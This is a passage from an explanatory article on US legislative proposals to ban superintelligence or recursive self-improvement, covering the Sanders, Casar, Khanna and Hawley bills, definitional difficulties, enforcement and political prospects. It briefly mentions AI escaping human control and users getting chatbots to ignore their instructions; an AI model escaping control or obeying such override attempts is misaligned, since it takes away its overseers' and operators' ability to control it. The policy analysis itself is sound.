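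Casar said other critics, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their worry is reasonable, given Scher and colleagues' estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill requires the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the American pause would begin even if no other country agreed to one.

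### A ban on recursive self-improvement alone

In November Casar proposed a much smaller measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He posted "Ban RSI" on X, then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might even get Republican support.

Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) had already reported in late September that another Democrat, Representative Ro Khanna of California, was proposing a temporary ban on recursive AI as part of a wider bill.

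A separate ban on recursive self-improvement would leave most uses of general models alone and directly address one of the dangers that worry Aguirre most. But someone would have to define the term. When asked how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, and Reason found that the bill uses the term only once and never defines it.

If Casar reused the first precursor characteristic, the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, the result wouldn't be a very skinny bill. That ability comes largely from being good at programming and running experiments, so a ban on models that have it would also take them away from people who use them to write accounting software.

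The alternative is to draw the line by use, so that companies could keep the models but not let them do AI research. An accountant's software would be unaffected. However, engineers at AI companies use coding models all day, and it's unclear when the models' help becomes recursive self-improvement. Fixing a bug in a training program presumably doesn't count, while letting thousands of agents choose, run and judge their own experiments for a month presumably does. A workable rule might require a person to approve each change to a model's training, though this wouldn't add much safety if a tired engineer were approving a hundred changes a day.

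Checking compliance would also be difficult. Companies do this work on their own computers, and an outsider who counted the chips couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had designed an experiment. Inspectors would need to read internal records, and companies would object because those records also contain their most valuable secrets.

Such a ban would still be less intrusive than the draft treaty's research ban, since people could keep inventing better training methods themselves. It would slow progress only to the extent that AI now contributes to it. METR's estimate suggests that this contribution could be substantial, at least at Anthropic.

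### Other definitions, and a new name for AI

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), also defines superintelligence but makes much less use of the definition. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, Hawley's definition includes both superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation. A system that answered questions at a superhuman level but never acted by itself could meet the first test in the Sanders bill without meeting Hawley's definition.

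Hawley's bill would set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the figure in the Sanders bill. The secretary of energy could propose a different definition of an advanced system, which Congress would have to approve. The government could use this process to update the number as training methods improve, although it might be slow.

The programme would help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent or escape human control. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would also draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. A vague definition is less harmful here than in the Sanders bill, because officials who disagree about whether a model is superintelligent can explain the disagreement in their report. Under the Sanders bill, a developer could face 20 years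 in prison and so needs to know before training starts whether a model would count as superintelligent.

Lawmakers could instead define what is narrow. They might exempt any chatbot that can discuss only one subject, such as train times. But a railway company may have built its chatbot by instructing a general model to talk only about trains. The product is narrow, but the model keeps all its general abilities, and users are good at getting chatbots to ignore their instructions. An exemption would have to specify whether it applied to the product or the model.

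The Trump administration has made the vocabulary more confusing. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". He had said a week earlier that he would use the term because "artificial" "makes it sound fake". He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", apparently meaning AI in general.

The order may well change what people think the Sanders bill would ban, although it can't change the ban itself because the bill has its own definition. In the government's new vocabulary, a program that forecasts the weather is "super intelligence", so a voter who hears that Congress might prohibit superintelligence could reasonably expect the ban to cover weather forecasting programs.

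### Prospects after January 2027

The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The next Congress will be more receptive, because Democrats are taking control of both houses. Birenbaum (2026) reports in *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* that Casar will again lead the Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet weekly with the incoming speaker, Hakeem Jeffries.

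That should help him get hearings, and perhaps a vote in the House. But passing a bill there takes 218 votes if every member votes, so the caucus would have to persuade many other Democrats or some Republicans. In the Senate, opponents can usually block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to advance it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists only two cosponsors, one from each party, even for Hawley's much milder bill.

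There is some support on the right. Sanders attended an AI conference alongside Steve Bannon in September, and Casar's hope that Republicans will vote for a ban on recursive self-improvement isn't absurd. A short bill on one practice would also be easier to pass than one that creates a government department.

Either bill would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Trump sees AI as a race that the United States is winning, and a pause on the largest models is close to the opposite of what he wants. Sanders may partly be preparing for a later election. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said in September (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). The full ban has little chance of becoming law before Trump's term ends in January 2029 unless he changes his mind.
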